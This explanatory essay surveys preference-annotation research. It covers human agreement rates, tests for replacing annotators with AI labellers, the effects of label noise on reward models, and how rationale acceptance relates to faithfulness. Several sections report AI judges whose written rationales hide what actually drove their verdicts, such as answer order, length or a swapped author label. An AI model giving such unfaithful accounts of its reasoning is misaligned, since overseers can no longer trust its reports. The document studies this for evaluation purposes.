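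### How often people agree without AI

The early figures are simple rates of agreement between two people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites 73–77% for the 2020 summary dataset, 63% for the helpful and harmless chatbot answers that Anthropic collected in 2022, and 60% for a music dataset. If ties aren't allowed and votes divide evenly, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Broukhim and colleagues warn against comparing such percentages across studies because the pairs and options differ.

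*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and more careful measurement, based on 5,651 pairs of long reports that AI agents had written after searching the web. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. Before starting, each expert had to reach 80% agreement with the researchers on 20 practice pairs. The instructions suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair and allowed no ties. The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, and all three chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs.

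Agreement varied by subject. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but only 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The comparisons were also close by design, because Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question. Experts would presumably have agreed more often when comparing a good report with a bad one.

People may also disagree because they are judging different things. For Omni-RewardBench, a test of reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (*Omni-Reward*, 2025) had annotators write an explicit criterion for each comparison. Three doctoral students then judged the two answers by that criterion alone. The team discarded 23% of instances because the criterion was invalid, and then another 15% because the preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs. Writing a usable criterion was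 evidently harder than applying one. Conflicts seem to have been less common than among the report experts, who split on 42% of pairs, and the stated criterion may be one reason. But Jin and colleagues don't define "conflicting".

MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers, has no such criterion for the overall choice. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains judgements by 227 crowdworkers, four for each comparison, including whether the preference was clear or slight. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 on a sample of MultiPref. Agreement was even lower for preferences between generated images (0.12), generated videos (0.04) and synthetic voices (0.01). The low figure for video suggests that Gemini's 60% agreement with people on the hard VA-Judger pairs may be better than it looks, although the two sets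 of clips are different.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that annotators agreed only slightly more often when they compared two answers directly than when they rated each one separately. Developers usually ask for comparisons because they assume these are easier. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students do both tasks at different times on 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students on each pair. The students gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) on 59% of pairs when they compared the answers, and on 54% when the researchers derived verdicts from separate ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between A and "neither" as smaller than one between A and B, was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings.

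In the same study, a student's direct choice matched the verdict implied by that student's own ratings on only 60% of pairs. By weighted kappa, students were somewhat more consistent with themselves (0.50) than with each other. The pairs that caused large disagreements also differed between direct choice and rating, with an overlap of only 0.25. Much of the disagreement in this dataset therefore seems to come from unstable judgements.

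People's preference between two answers can depend on whether they read or hear them. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts with two chatbot answers each and had one group of people read the answers while another group heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. About nine people in each group rated each answer. The two groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance.

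Noise in the ratings explains part of this. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers and not from the raters. For a single rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio. Averaging over $k$ raters raises a reliability of $r$ to

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

which gives 0.49 for three readers and 0.74 for nine. The averages of nine listeners had a reliability of 0.81. If readers and listeners had shared the same preferences, averages this reliable should have picked the same winner on something like 78 prompts. (This assumes normally distributed scores, and that the gap between two answers is as reliable as the ratings themselves, which is probably optimistic.) The shortfall suggests that people really do judge spoken answers differently. A developer who trains a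 voice assistant therefore can't use readers' preferences as the human standard, even if the readers agree with each other perfectly.

### From kappa to the accuracy of one annotator

Agreement between people doesn't directly measure how accurate each of them is. When two people disagree, at least one must be wrong, if there is a right answer at all, but two people who agree may both be wrong. A simple model connects the two quantities. Suppose each pair has one better answer, the votes divide evenly between A and B, and each annotator independently finds the better answer with probability $a$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their raw agreement is

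$$\bar P = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

With evenly divided votes, Fleiss' kappa is $2\bar P - 1$. Substituting gives

$$\kappa = 2a^2 + 2(1-a)^2 - 1 = 4a^2 - 4a + 1 = (2a-1)^2$$

and therefore $a = (1+\sqrt{\kappa})/2$. The kappa of 0.81 for Omni-Preference implies that each annotator was right 95% of the time. The kappa of 0.428 for the research reports implies 83%.

An AI labeller that is right 83% of the time would be about as accurate as one of the report experts. On Omni-Preference, it would make more than three times as many mistakes as one of the annotators (17% against 5%).

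Validation studies measure how often the AI label matches a majority label, but the majority is sometimes wrong. A fair comparison is how often another person, whose vote didn't count towards the majority, would match it. The model gives the following figures for a panel of three.

| Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement | One annotator is right | A further annotator matches the majority | A perfect judge matches the majority |
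|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 72% | 64% | 81% |
| 0.428 | 71% | 83% | 78% | 92% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 89% | 86% | 96% |
| 0.81 | 90.5% | 95% | 94% | 99% |

The difference between matching the majority and being right is large when kappa is low. A labelling model that matched the report experts' majority on 83% of pairs would do better than a fourth expert, who would match the majority on only 78%. The model would be right on about 89% of pairs, because the majority would be wrong on some of the pairs where they disagreed. When kappa is 0.81, the majority is almost always right, so the difference hardly matters.

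Current evidence on the report pairs favours human labels. Lv and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, to choose between the two reports in each pair in their test set, and it matched the experts' majority on 59.9% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 57.2%. The team also trained a smaller model to write a scoring guide for each question, and a judging model using these guides reached 65.7%. Newer models may do better, but these results are well below the 78% agreement expected from another expert.

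Lv and colleagues interpret the same results more favourably. They treat the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and conclude that 65.7% closes most of the gap. In the simple model, however, the upper bound is 92%, because a perfect judge can disagree with the majority only where the majority is wrong. Two experts agree with each other less often, because either can be wrong. The bound can fall to 71.4% only under an extreme assumption about how difficulty varies between pairs.

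Some studies avoid the need for a model by measuring AI–human and human–human agreement on the same pairs. The Chinese legal benchmark described earlier did so, and its automatic labels were about as good as a second person's. The two rates are comparable only if they come from the same pairs. Lee and colleagues at Google reported 78% agreement for AI labels on summaries, which looks slightly better than the 73–77% for two people, but the 78% covers only pairs on which the annotator was highly confident. Two people would probably have agreed more often on those pairs too.

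### Where the simple model fails

Real pairs aren't equally difficult. Suppose annotators always agree on 81% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 19%. Kappa is again 0.81, but the average annotator is right on 90.5% of pairs, not 95%. In general, if annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, the last three figures in each row of the table can fall as low as that row's raw agreement. They fall that low when every pair is either obvious or labelled at random, which is the assumption under which Lv and colleagues' ceiling of 71.4% would be correct. A real dataset probably lies between this case and the equal difficulty that the formula assumes.

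For Omni-Preference, the AI labels still do worse than another person would. They match the majority 83% of the time, compared with about 90% for another person, even on the assumption least favourable to the annotators. For the research reports, another person would match the majority 71% to 78% of the time, depending on the assumption, so the AI labels still do worse there, but by less than the table suggests.

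The formula doesn't work with ties because it allows only two verdicts. Ties also lower the measured accuracy of AI labels that must name a winner. Excluding the 17 ties assumed in the earlier example would raise the measured accuracy for Omni-Preference to 88% and close much of the gap with a human annotator.

Shared errors are harder to detect. If all four annotators overlook the same detail in a video, they agree and kappa rises, even though they are all wrong. The formula then overstates $a$, and an AI label counts as correct only if it misses the same detail.

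Finally, there may be no better answer. If 70% of people prefer a brief reply and 30% a detailed one, raw agreement would be 58% even if each person is entirely consistent. The formula would then give $a = 0.70$, but this is the share of people who prefer the brief reply, not anyone's accuracy.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

Comparing accuracies by eye also doesn't show how much of a difference is due to chance or how large a loss is acceptable. Three published procedures use a statistical test instead. Each compares an AI model with individual people, and none requires known correct answers.

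Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove one annotator at a time and check whether the AI model or the removed annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. The test can be used on preference pairs and needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

1. Remove one annotator. For each pair, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same verdict as the AI model, and the share who gave the same verdict as the removed person.
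2. Count the pairs on which the AI model did at least as well as the person, and the pairs on which the person did at least as well as the AI model. A draw counts for both.
3. Subtract a cost margin, $\varepsilon$, from the person's share of pairs, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI model's share is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting the results for the number of tests.
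5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators for whom the AI model passed. If it is at least 0.5, the test supports using the AI model in place of a person.

For instance, suppose the three remaining annotators voted A, A and B. If the removed person's label was A and the AI model's was B, the person's label matches two of the three votes and the model's matches one, so the person wins the pair. If both labels were A, the pair is a draw and doesn't affect the difference between them.

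Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets, prompting each model in four ways. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the final choice should ideally be checked on fresh items.

The Statistical Turing Test, which He and colleagues introduced in the same year, measures agreement across the whole panel. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the researcher calculates agreement among all the human annotators, then replaces all of one annotator's votes with the AI model's and calculates agreement again. The researcher repeats this for each annotator, averages the results, and resamples the items to estimate the uncertainty. The AI model passes if the average is statistically equivalent to the agreement among the human annotators, within a margin based on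 how much two groups of people differ in their agreement.

The test checks for equivalence, so an AI model can fail it by raising agreement too much. This makes sense if the aim is to imitate a human crowd, including its variety. But someone who wants reliable labels would end up rejecting a model for being more consistent than a typical annotator.

Both tests require the same people to label every item. Large preference datasets are rarely labelled this way, since hundreds of people may each contribute a few judgements. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 didn't meet this requirement. Their own test, AltRA-Test, needs only three or more human votes per item and doesn't use the annotators' identities.

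AltRA-Test draws as many items as the sample contains, at random and with replacement. For each one it draws three human votes and makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the AI model's vote. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels, $R_h$, and for the mixed panels, $R_m$. The allowed loss of agreement depends on how much the people disagreed:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

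so replacing one person may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40 and alpha may fall by 0.04. (For panels of more than three, the formula reduces the margin in proportion, because one vote then has less influence.) The procedure repeats the drawing 300 times and records $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$ each time. The AI model passes if the 5th percentile of these values is above zero, which means the loss stayed within the margin in about 95% of the resamples.

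Omar and colleagues chose the 10% by simulation, using artificial items with known correct labels. With 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the simulated AI models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the more accurate models. When the tests wrongly passed models at the same rate, AltRA-Test correctly passed more models than the two earlier tests did.

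### Where AI models pass

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 AI models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations (35%) of model and dataset passed. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised the number to 95 (47%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

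Results depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, but none passed on Loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90. The best model there lowered alpha to 0.61, although the margin allowed a drop of only 0.01. Good labelling on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will label another task well.

In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, swapping a person for the AI model increased agreement. This would happen if the model were more accurate than a typical annotator, or if it had learned the same mistakes that people make. Omar and colleagues checked accuracy directly on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct categories, where people were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate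 combinations did.

Models that passed with 300 items usually needed far fewer. The median across models was 111 items, which supports the rule of thumb that about 100 are enough. The rule is based on models that ended up passing, and a model whose loss is close to the margin would need more. Kong and colleagues' sample size of 300 pairs would usually be enough for such a test.

AltRA-Test has a weakness when human agreement is very low, as it is in many preference datasets. The allowed loss is largest when people hardly agree, yet there is then little agreement to lose. In the simulations, an AI model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets this condition, but the sets of generated images, videos and voices don't. A pass on those sets would mean that the AI labels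 are no worse than human labels that are close to noise.

### Omni-Preference as a worked example

Kong and colleagues haven't published the individual votes, so nobody outside the team can run these tests on Omni-Preference. The simple model can still illustrate what the result might be if each annotator is right 95% of the time, the AI label is right 83% of the time, and their errors are independent.

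A panel of three people contains three pairs of annotators, each with an expected kappa of 0.81. Replacing one person leaves one pair of people and creates two pairs of a person and the AI model. For evenly divided votes, the kappa between two raters who are right with probabilities $a$ and $q$ is $(2a-1)(2q-1)$, which here is $0.90 \times 0.66 = 0.594$. The mixed panel's kappa is the average over its three pairs:

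$$\frac{0.81 + 0.594 + 0.594}{3} \approx 0.67$$

Kappa falls by 0.14, while the margin allows a loss of 0.019. The AI labels would fail AltRA-Test clearly.

The result changes little under other assumptions. If all the human disagreement were in coin-toss pairs, the mixed kappa would be about 0.71, still a loss of 0.10. If the AI labels were right on 88% of pairs, as in the example with 17 ties, the mixed kappa would be about 0.73. To pass in a large sample, the AI labels would have to be right on about 93% of pairs. With report experts whose kappa was 0.428, 76% would be enough.

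The Alternative Annotator Test could give a different verdict on the same votes. Under the same assumptions, the removed person would beat the AI model on about 16% of pairs and lose to it on about 4%, a difference of 12 points. The AI model would therefore fail with a margin of 0.1, or 10 points, but pass with a margin of 0.2 and 300 pairs. Under these assumptions, the margin is roughly the number of percentage points by which the AI labels may be less accurate than a person's, so choosing it means deciding how much accuracy to give up for cheaper labels. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results.

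The comparison also depends on which people the AI would replace. A company that needed 41,000 human labels would probably hire a larger and less specialised workforce than Kong and colleagues used for their check, with one person judging each pair. If those workers were right only 80% of the time, the AI labels would be more accurate. A fair trial would have such workers label a few hundred pairs without AI, then compare their labels and the AI's with the specialists' majority judgement.

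### What wrong labels do to training

AI labels that fail a replacement test can still be useful for training, because a reward model learns from many labels. The effect of a 17% error rate depends on whether the errors are random.

Suppose they are, so that every label has the same 17% chance of pointing the wrong way. Out of 100 similar pairs, 83 labels push the reward model in the right direction and 17 push it in the wrong one. The net push is 66, so the average signal shrinks to 66% of what perfect labels would provide:

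$$1 - 2 \times 0.17 = 0.66$$

Most noisy labels still favour the kind of answer that most correct labels would favour. If a share $p$ of correct labels would favour it, the share of noisy labels that do is $0.17 + 0.66p$, which is above one half whenever $p$ is. With enough data, the reward model still ranks the answers in the right order, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

More labels can compensate for random errors. The number needed to measure a weak preference with a given precision is proportional to the inverse square of the signal, which is the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones. AI labels with 17% random error have a signal of 66%, so about 2.3 times as many are needed as with perfect labels. A person who is right 95% of the time has a signal of 90%, so about 1.9 AI labels would match one of that person's. At the 2023 prices quoted earlier, those AI labels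 would cost about ten cents and the human label 75 cents. If the errors were random, AI labelling would be an easy choice even for a dataset on which it failed every replacement test.

Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the shorter answer is better in a quarter of the pairs, and a labelling model with a length bias mislabels 68% of those but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is again 17%. But on the pairs where the shorter answer is better, most of the labels favour the longer one, and the reward model would learn to do the same even with ten times as many labels.

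Real errors are presumably a mixture of both kinds. A validation study can look for systematic errors by comparing its mismatches with the pairs on which the AI label was right. If the AI model chose the longer answer in 80% of the mismatches but only 55% of the matches, length bias is a likely cause. The 51 mismatches in Omni-Preference would be enough to detect a difference that large. The same comparison can test for bias toward an answer position or a particular generator.

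Human-only labels also have systematic errors. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, people gave higher ratings to longer answers, more so when reading than when listening. They also gave higher ratings to whichever answer came second. The longer answers may have been better, but the order was random, so the preference for the second answer is a bias. But a dataset labelled by hundreds of people mixes many individual tendencies, whereas a single labelling model has the same tendencies on every pair.

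Several human votes on one pair also contain information that a single verdict lacks. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, using agreement among the four annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was. The training objective encouraged larger score gaps on pairs with more agreement. This method raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test that uses different data, by 3.0 percentage points over standard training, and it matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs. When the team ranked the pairs at random instead of by agreement, the reward models did no better on that test than with standard training, so the gain came from the votes. Developers who replace four people with one AI verdict lose this information and some accuracy.

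### Whether the majority is the right standard

The discussion so far has treated the majority label as the target. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object that people disagree systematically about values, how to interpret the instructions, and how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, so the same answer can reasonably receive quite different judgements. They argue that reducing these judgements to one score erases the disagreement. They built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer, and found that the scores tended to form separate clusters where human annotators disagreed more.

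A majority vote also ignores how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B, perhaps because A contains a joke they find insulting. The vote favours A, although choosing B might leave people better off overall. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard reward-model training effectively ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, not by the average benefit to the people judging them.

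Majority labels also exaggerate small leads. If 60% of people prefer brief answers, a reward model trained on individual votes learns a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of brief answers. Majority labels from panels of three favour the brief answer in 65% of pairs, which raises the gap to 0.6. With panels of nine, the gap is 1.0. Larger panels reduce noise when there is a right answer, but they make the popular taste look more dominant than it is when people have different tastes.

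Omar and colleagues give the usual practical reply that most annotation exists to train or evaluate models and needs one target per item, so the signal that annotators share is what matters. A chatbot has to give some answer, and without information about the user, the one that most people prefer is a sensible default. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results partly support this reply. The students in their study often contradicted their own earlier verdicts, and few pairs were ambiguous in both tasks, so preserving every vote as a point of view would have preserved many mistakes.

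This reply is convincing for pairs that differ in accuracy or completeness, where annotators in the minority have usually missed something. It is much weaker for pairs that involve humour, politics or what counts as offensive. Replacing people with an AI model doesn't avoid the problem, since the model also gives one verdict per pair and may reflect one group's views more than another's.

Omar and colleagues used DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from different backgrounds had rated for safety. Four AI models passed AltRA-Test when the panels came from the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group when the test was repeated within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, all failed among Latinx annotators, which the pooled result didn't show. Testing each group separately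 requires at least three votes per item from every group, so a validation study with only four annotators can't do it.

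## What a rationale acceptance rate measures

Some reward models are trained to generate rationales, so dataset builders check the rationales in the training data as well as the labels. For Omni-Preference, 79% of the rationales received "accept" votes from at least three of the four annotators. That figure is hard to interpret because one "accept" vote covers several judgements about the rationale, and the percentage depends on how many votes a rationale needs to count as accepted.

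### Four properties of a rationale

Suppose a video shows a woman pouring milk into a bowl of cereal, and the question is what she does with the milk. Answer A is that she pours it into a glass, and answer B is that she pours it into a bowl. A labelling model picks A, with the rationale that A correctly identifies the glass while B mentions a bowl that never appears.

This rationale is plausible, meaning it reads well and sounds believable. It is also consistent with the verdict, since A would be the better answer if the claims were true. But it isn't grounded, because the bowl does appear in the video. A rationale is faithful if it reports what led the model to its verdict. This one is false, but it is still faithful if the model mistook the bowl for a glass. It is unfaithful if the model picked A because A came first in the prompt and then wrote something to justify the choice.

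Annotators can judge a rationale's plausibility from its text alone, and its consistency from the text, the verdict and the two answers. To judge grounding, they have to check each claim against the image or recording. An Omni-Preference rationale comments on five criteria, so this can mean replaying a clip several times, and a hurried annotator may accept a detail because it sounds right. Annotators cannot judge faithfulness, because the text looks the same whether or not the reasons it gives influenced the model's verdict.

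The word "faithful" causes some confusion because it can refer to either the model's computation or the evidence. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) defines it as being supported by "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence". Annotators can check the evidence but not the computation, so when they judge whether a rationale is faithful to an image, they are judging grounding, which is whether the image supports the rationale.

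Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something in the input that shouldn't matter, most simply by reversing the order of the answers. A model that always picks the first answer will produce a rationale for A in one order and for B in the other, and probably neither rationale will mention the order.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, changed the supposed author instead. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each of the 30 styles. Thirteen language models chose which of the two passages better matched each style. They picked GPT-4's passages 30% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 64% of the time when the labels were swapped, so swapping the labels changed at least a third of the verdicts. Haverals and Martin also report that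 evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on who had supposedly written them. Someone who read only a model's comments on the style couldn't tell that its choice had depended on the label.

For Omni-Preference, it isn't clear whose reasoning a rationale should be faithful to. When the two labelling models agreed on the winner but gave slightly different scores, Kong and colleagues merged the models' reasons criterion by criterion to keep either model's style from dominating, so the resulting text doesn't represent any single model's reasoning. Merging could also put incompatible reasons side by side, for example if one model rejected an answer for inventing an object and the other found it accurate but repetitive. Annotators might notice the contradiction, but they couldn't tell which reason had decided the label.

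How much faithfulness matters depends on how the rationales are used. A reward model can learn from a true and relevant reason even if it did not influence the labelling model's choice. But someone who reads the rationales to find out why labels are wrong needs faithful ones, and a model with a length bias is unlikely to write that it chose an answer for its length. Kong and colleagues argue that written reasons make their reward model easier to audit. An auditor can check the model's claims about a video, but the written reasons are much less help in finding out why it preferred an answer.

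### Reasons written to fit a known verdict

A rationale can be plausible and consistent by design. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two answers a person from a particular country would prefer. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the rationales for the training data. Its prompt contained the person's background, one of the answers and a label stating whether the person had chosen it, and required the conclusion to match the label.

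In one published example, a young American man prefers advice on living with ADHD that recommends flexibility over advice that recommends a fixed schedule. The model's rationale for choosing the flexible advice is that he likely has a "preference for structured solutions", but its rationale for rejecting the schedule is that he may value flexibility. Each rationale sounds reasonable by itself, and the model could probably have generated equally reasonable ones for the opposite choice.

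An annotator can confirm that these rationales read well and support the label, but nobody can check what they claim about the man's personality, since the prompt gives only demographic details such as his age, education and politics. Dey and colleagues present the rationales as plausible explanations, not as facts about anyone's inner state. They use the rationales only as context and avoid training their models to reproduce them word for word, because many others would be equally plausible for the same choice. Omni-RRM is trained to write its rationales, so the quality of each one matters more.

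### One vote or several ratings

Researchers were already collecting accept-or-reject votes on free-text explanations before chatbots were common. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe et al., 2022) used crowdworkers' votes on whether GPT-3's explanations were acceptable to train a filter. It also collected ratings of separate attributes, such as whether an explanation was factual, was grammatical and added new information. A single vote suits a filter, which only has to keep or discard each explanation, but is much less useful for finding out what is wrong with the rejected ones.

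Li and colleagues tried to find out which attributes of an answer lead people to prefer it overall. They took 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from the MT-Bench test, each with chatbot answers that people had already compared. The "rationales" were the worked answers themselves. Three language models scored them on 12 attributes, and three of the researchers scored a random sample. The team then trained a statistical model to predict people's preferences from the scores, and ranked the attributes by how much they contributed to its predictions.

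This gave eight rankings, one for each combination of dataset and source of scores. Correctness was among the top five attributes in all eight, and completeness in seven. Plausibility, which the team defined as sounding right regardless of truth, was in the top five in all four rankings for Chatbot Arena, and ranked above correctness when people supplied the scores. Faithfulness was in the top five in only one ranking.

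The results suggest that both correctness and plausibility can lead people to approve a rationale. This evidence is indirect because people chose between answers to a question rather than voting on whether to accept a rationale. Correct answers also tend to sound plausible, so the two attributes are difficult to separate statistically. The team didn't measure how well the three human scorers agreed.

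For *PALMs*, two experts each gave 600 ratings of rationales on a five-point scale, 12 for each of 50 instances. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.61 for the rationales about human values. This suggests that they applied the scale fairly similarly, but it doesn't show whether they thought the rationales were good. As with pairs that share a video, several ratings of the same instance also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ratings would.

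A more objective test is possible when the rationale is a selection of words from the input. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compares the words models selected as their reasons with the words people marked. On one dataset, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the part of the dataset. The human markings serve as an answer key, so nobody has to judge whether the model's selection seems acceptable. The test is harder to apply to free-text rationales, because two good ones may have few words in common. It also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a model can mark the same words as people while relying on other words for its answer.

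### How many votes a rationale needs

Suppose each of four annotators accepts a rationale with probability 0.78, independently of the others. The share of rationales that at least three of them accept is

$$0.78^4 + 4 \times 0.78^3 \times 0.22 = 0.370 + 0.418 = 0.788$$

or 79%. If the rule required all four votes, only 37% would pass, and if it required two, 96% would. If the annotators always agreed with each other, every rule would give 78%.

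The three-vote rule seems harmless here only because 0.78 is close to the acceptance rate that the rule leaves unchanged. If votes are independent, the rule raises an individual acceptance rate of 90% to 95% and lowers a rate of 60% to 48%.

The published figure for Omni-Preference therefore gives only a rough idea of how often a single annotator accepted a rationale. The rate could be as low as 59%, if every passing rationale got exactly three votes and every failing one got none, or as high as 89%, if every passing rationale got four votes and every failing one got two. The number of votes for each rationale would remove this uncertainty. A kappa for the acceptance votes would help less, because kappa tends to be low when most items pass.

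Zhang and Su published both kinds of figure in an audit of rationales about drama scripts. They prompted the same language model without a rubric, with a plain rubric, and with a structured rubric that required it to locate evidence in the script. The audit covered 32 pairs of scripts on which the original annotators had disagreed. Five new reviewers voted on whether each rationale was reasonable and whether the evidence supported it. A rationale passed if at least three voted "yes", and "uncertain" counted against it.

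| Instructions | Individual "yes" votes on evidence | Rationales that passed on evidence | Median quoted evidence per script | Accuracy of verdicts on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 58% | 50% | 76 characters | 55.3% |
| Plain rubric | 69% | 78% | 435 characters | 55.8% |
| Structured rubric | 77% | 91% | 779 characters | 53.8% |

The first and last rows differ by 19 points in individual votes and by 41 points in majority votes. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the majorities would think the reviewers found the difference much clearer than they did.

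The last two columns matter more for interpreting acceptance. The structured rubric produced about ten times as much quoted evidence as no rubric, and reviewers found 30 of its 32 rationales reasonable, compared with 17 without a rubric, but its verdicts were no more accurate. All three accuracies are low partly because about a third of the verdicts were ties, which counted as errors. Reviewers may have accepted more rationales because the evidence was better, or because the amount of it impressed them. Zhang and Su can't separate these explanations, so they report acceptance and accuracy separately. In either case, a builder who chose instructions by acceptance rate would have picked the structured rubric without getting more accurate labels.

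### Accepted rationales for wrong labels

A persuasive rationale for a wrong label is probably the most harmful kind of training example, since it teaches a reward model both the wrong verdict and a convincing way to defend it. An accuracy of 83% and an acceptance rate of 79% are not enough to determine how many of these examples a dataset contains. They could make up anywhere from none to 17% of all pairs, and the upper figure would be 22% of the accepted rationales.

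The published Omni-Preference figures imply 51 wrong labels and 65 rejected rationales in the sample of 300. The table shows three ways they could overlap.

| | Right label, accepted | Right label, rejected | Wrong label, accepted | Wrong label, rejected | Label accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators reject every rationale for a wrong label | 235 | 14 | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| Acceptance is unrelated to the label | 195 | 54 | 40 | 11 | 83% |
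| Annotators accept every rationale for a wrong label | 184 | 65 | 51 | 0 | 78% |

If the first row were true, discarding rejected rationales along with their labels would remove every wrong label. If the last row were true, it would remove only correct labels and make the remaining ones less accurate overall. The real figures are probably between the first two rows, because a rationale for a wrong label often has to misdescribe something. Nobody can confirm this from the two percentages, but Kong and colleagues had the data to publish the four counts.

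The counts would also indicate what annotators meant by "accept". If they accepted a rationale only when they agreed with its verdict, no accepted rationale could support a wrong label, because acceptance takes three votes out of four and those three annotators would form a majority for the AI label. So if a rationale for a wrong label was accepted, at least one annotator must have accepted it while disagreeing with its verdict. A careful annotator could do this by taking the question to be whether the reasons are coherent and support the stated verdict. A rationale can meet that standard while leaving out a more important point in favour of the other answer.

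At least 14 of the rejected rationales must belong to correct labels, where the labelling models picked the answer that people preferred but gave reasons that people found unconvincing. A reward model that outputs only a score could still train on these pairs. For one that learns to write reasons, it would make sense to keep the labels and rewrite the rationales.

### Checking reasons without reading them

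For VA-Judger, Huang and colleagues checked the format of Gemini's rationales and compared its verdicts and scores with the clips people had chosen and the aspects they had marked, but did not ask anyone to accept or reject the rationales. These checks left usable rationales for 4,436 of the 9,146 hard pairs.

Most of the rejections were probably due to the verdict. Gemini had agreed with people on 60% of hard pairs in the pilot, which would leave about 5,490 matching verdicts. The format and score conditions would then have removed another 1,050 or so. (This assumes one attempt per pair, and a pilot of 200 pairs makes it a rough estimate.)

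The main strength of this filter is that people choose before any rationale can influence them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading an argument can change a person's judgement, so an acceptance vote partly measures how persuasive the rationale is. The filter's main weakness is that nobody reads the rationales, so one can pass even if it describes something that isn't in the clip.

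The scores may do little to restrict the text, as the published example of VA-Judger's output shows. The winning clip scores at least three points higher on all five aspects, so the judgement would pass no matter which aspects a person had marked. Yet the text faults the winner for using "a real-name actress for the voiceover instead of an adult woman", which makes little sense. If Gemini also tends to score its preferred clip higher on every aspect, checking the marked aspects adds little to checking the verdict.

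Some of the matching verdicts may also be lucky guesses. Suppose Gemini recognised the deciding difference in 20% of the hard pairs and guessed on the rest. It would be right on half of its guesses, which gives the observed 60%. Two thirds of the matching verdicts would then be guesses, each with reasons attached. The score condition would remove some of these guesses, but not those where the scores all favour the chosen clip. This is an extreme case, since a model can also have partial information about a pair, but it is consistent with the 60%.

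| Rationale | Acceptance vote | VA-Judger's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive reasons for the wrong clip | May pass | Fails |
| Right clip, but a false detail in the text | Fails if annotators check the detail | Passes if the scores fit |
| Right clip by a lucky guess | Passes if the reasons sound right | Passes if the scores fit |
| Sound reasons for a clip that the annotator happened not to prefer | May pass | Fails |
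| True reasons that played no part in the model's choice | Passes | Passes if the scores fit |

The fourth row matters for VA-Judger because the clips in hard pairs are of similar quality, so some rejected rationales may have described a reasonable preference. Losing those rationales is acceptable if the aim is a clean training set, but 4,436 out of 9,146 would be a misleading measure of how many of Gemini's rationales were good.

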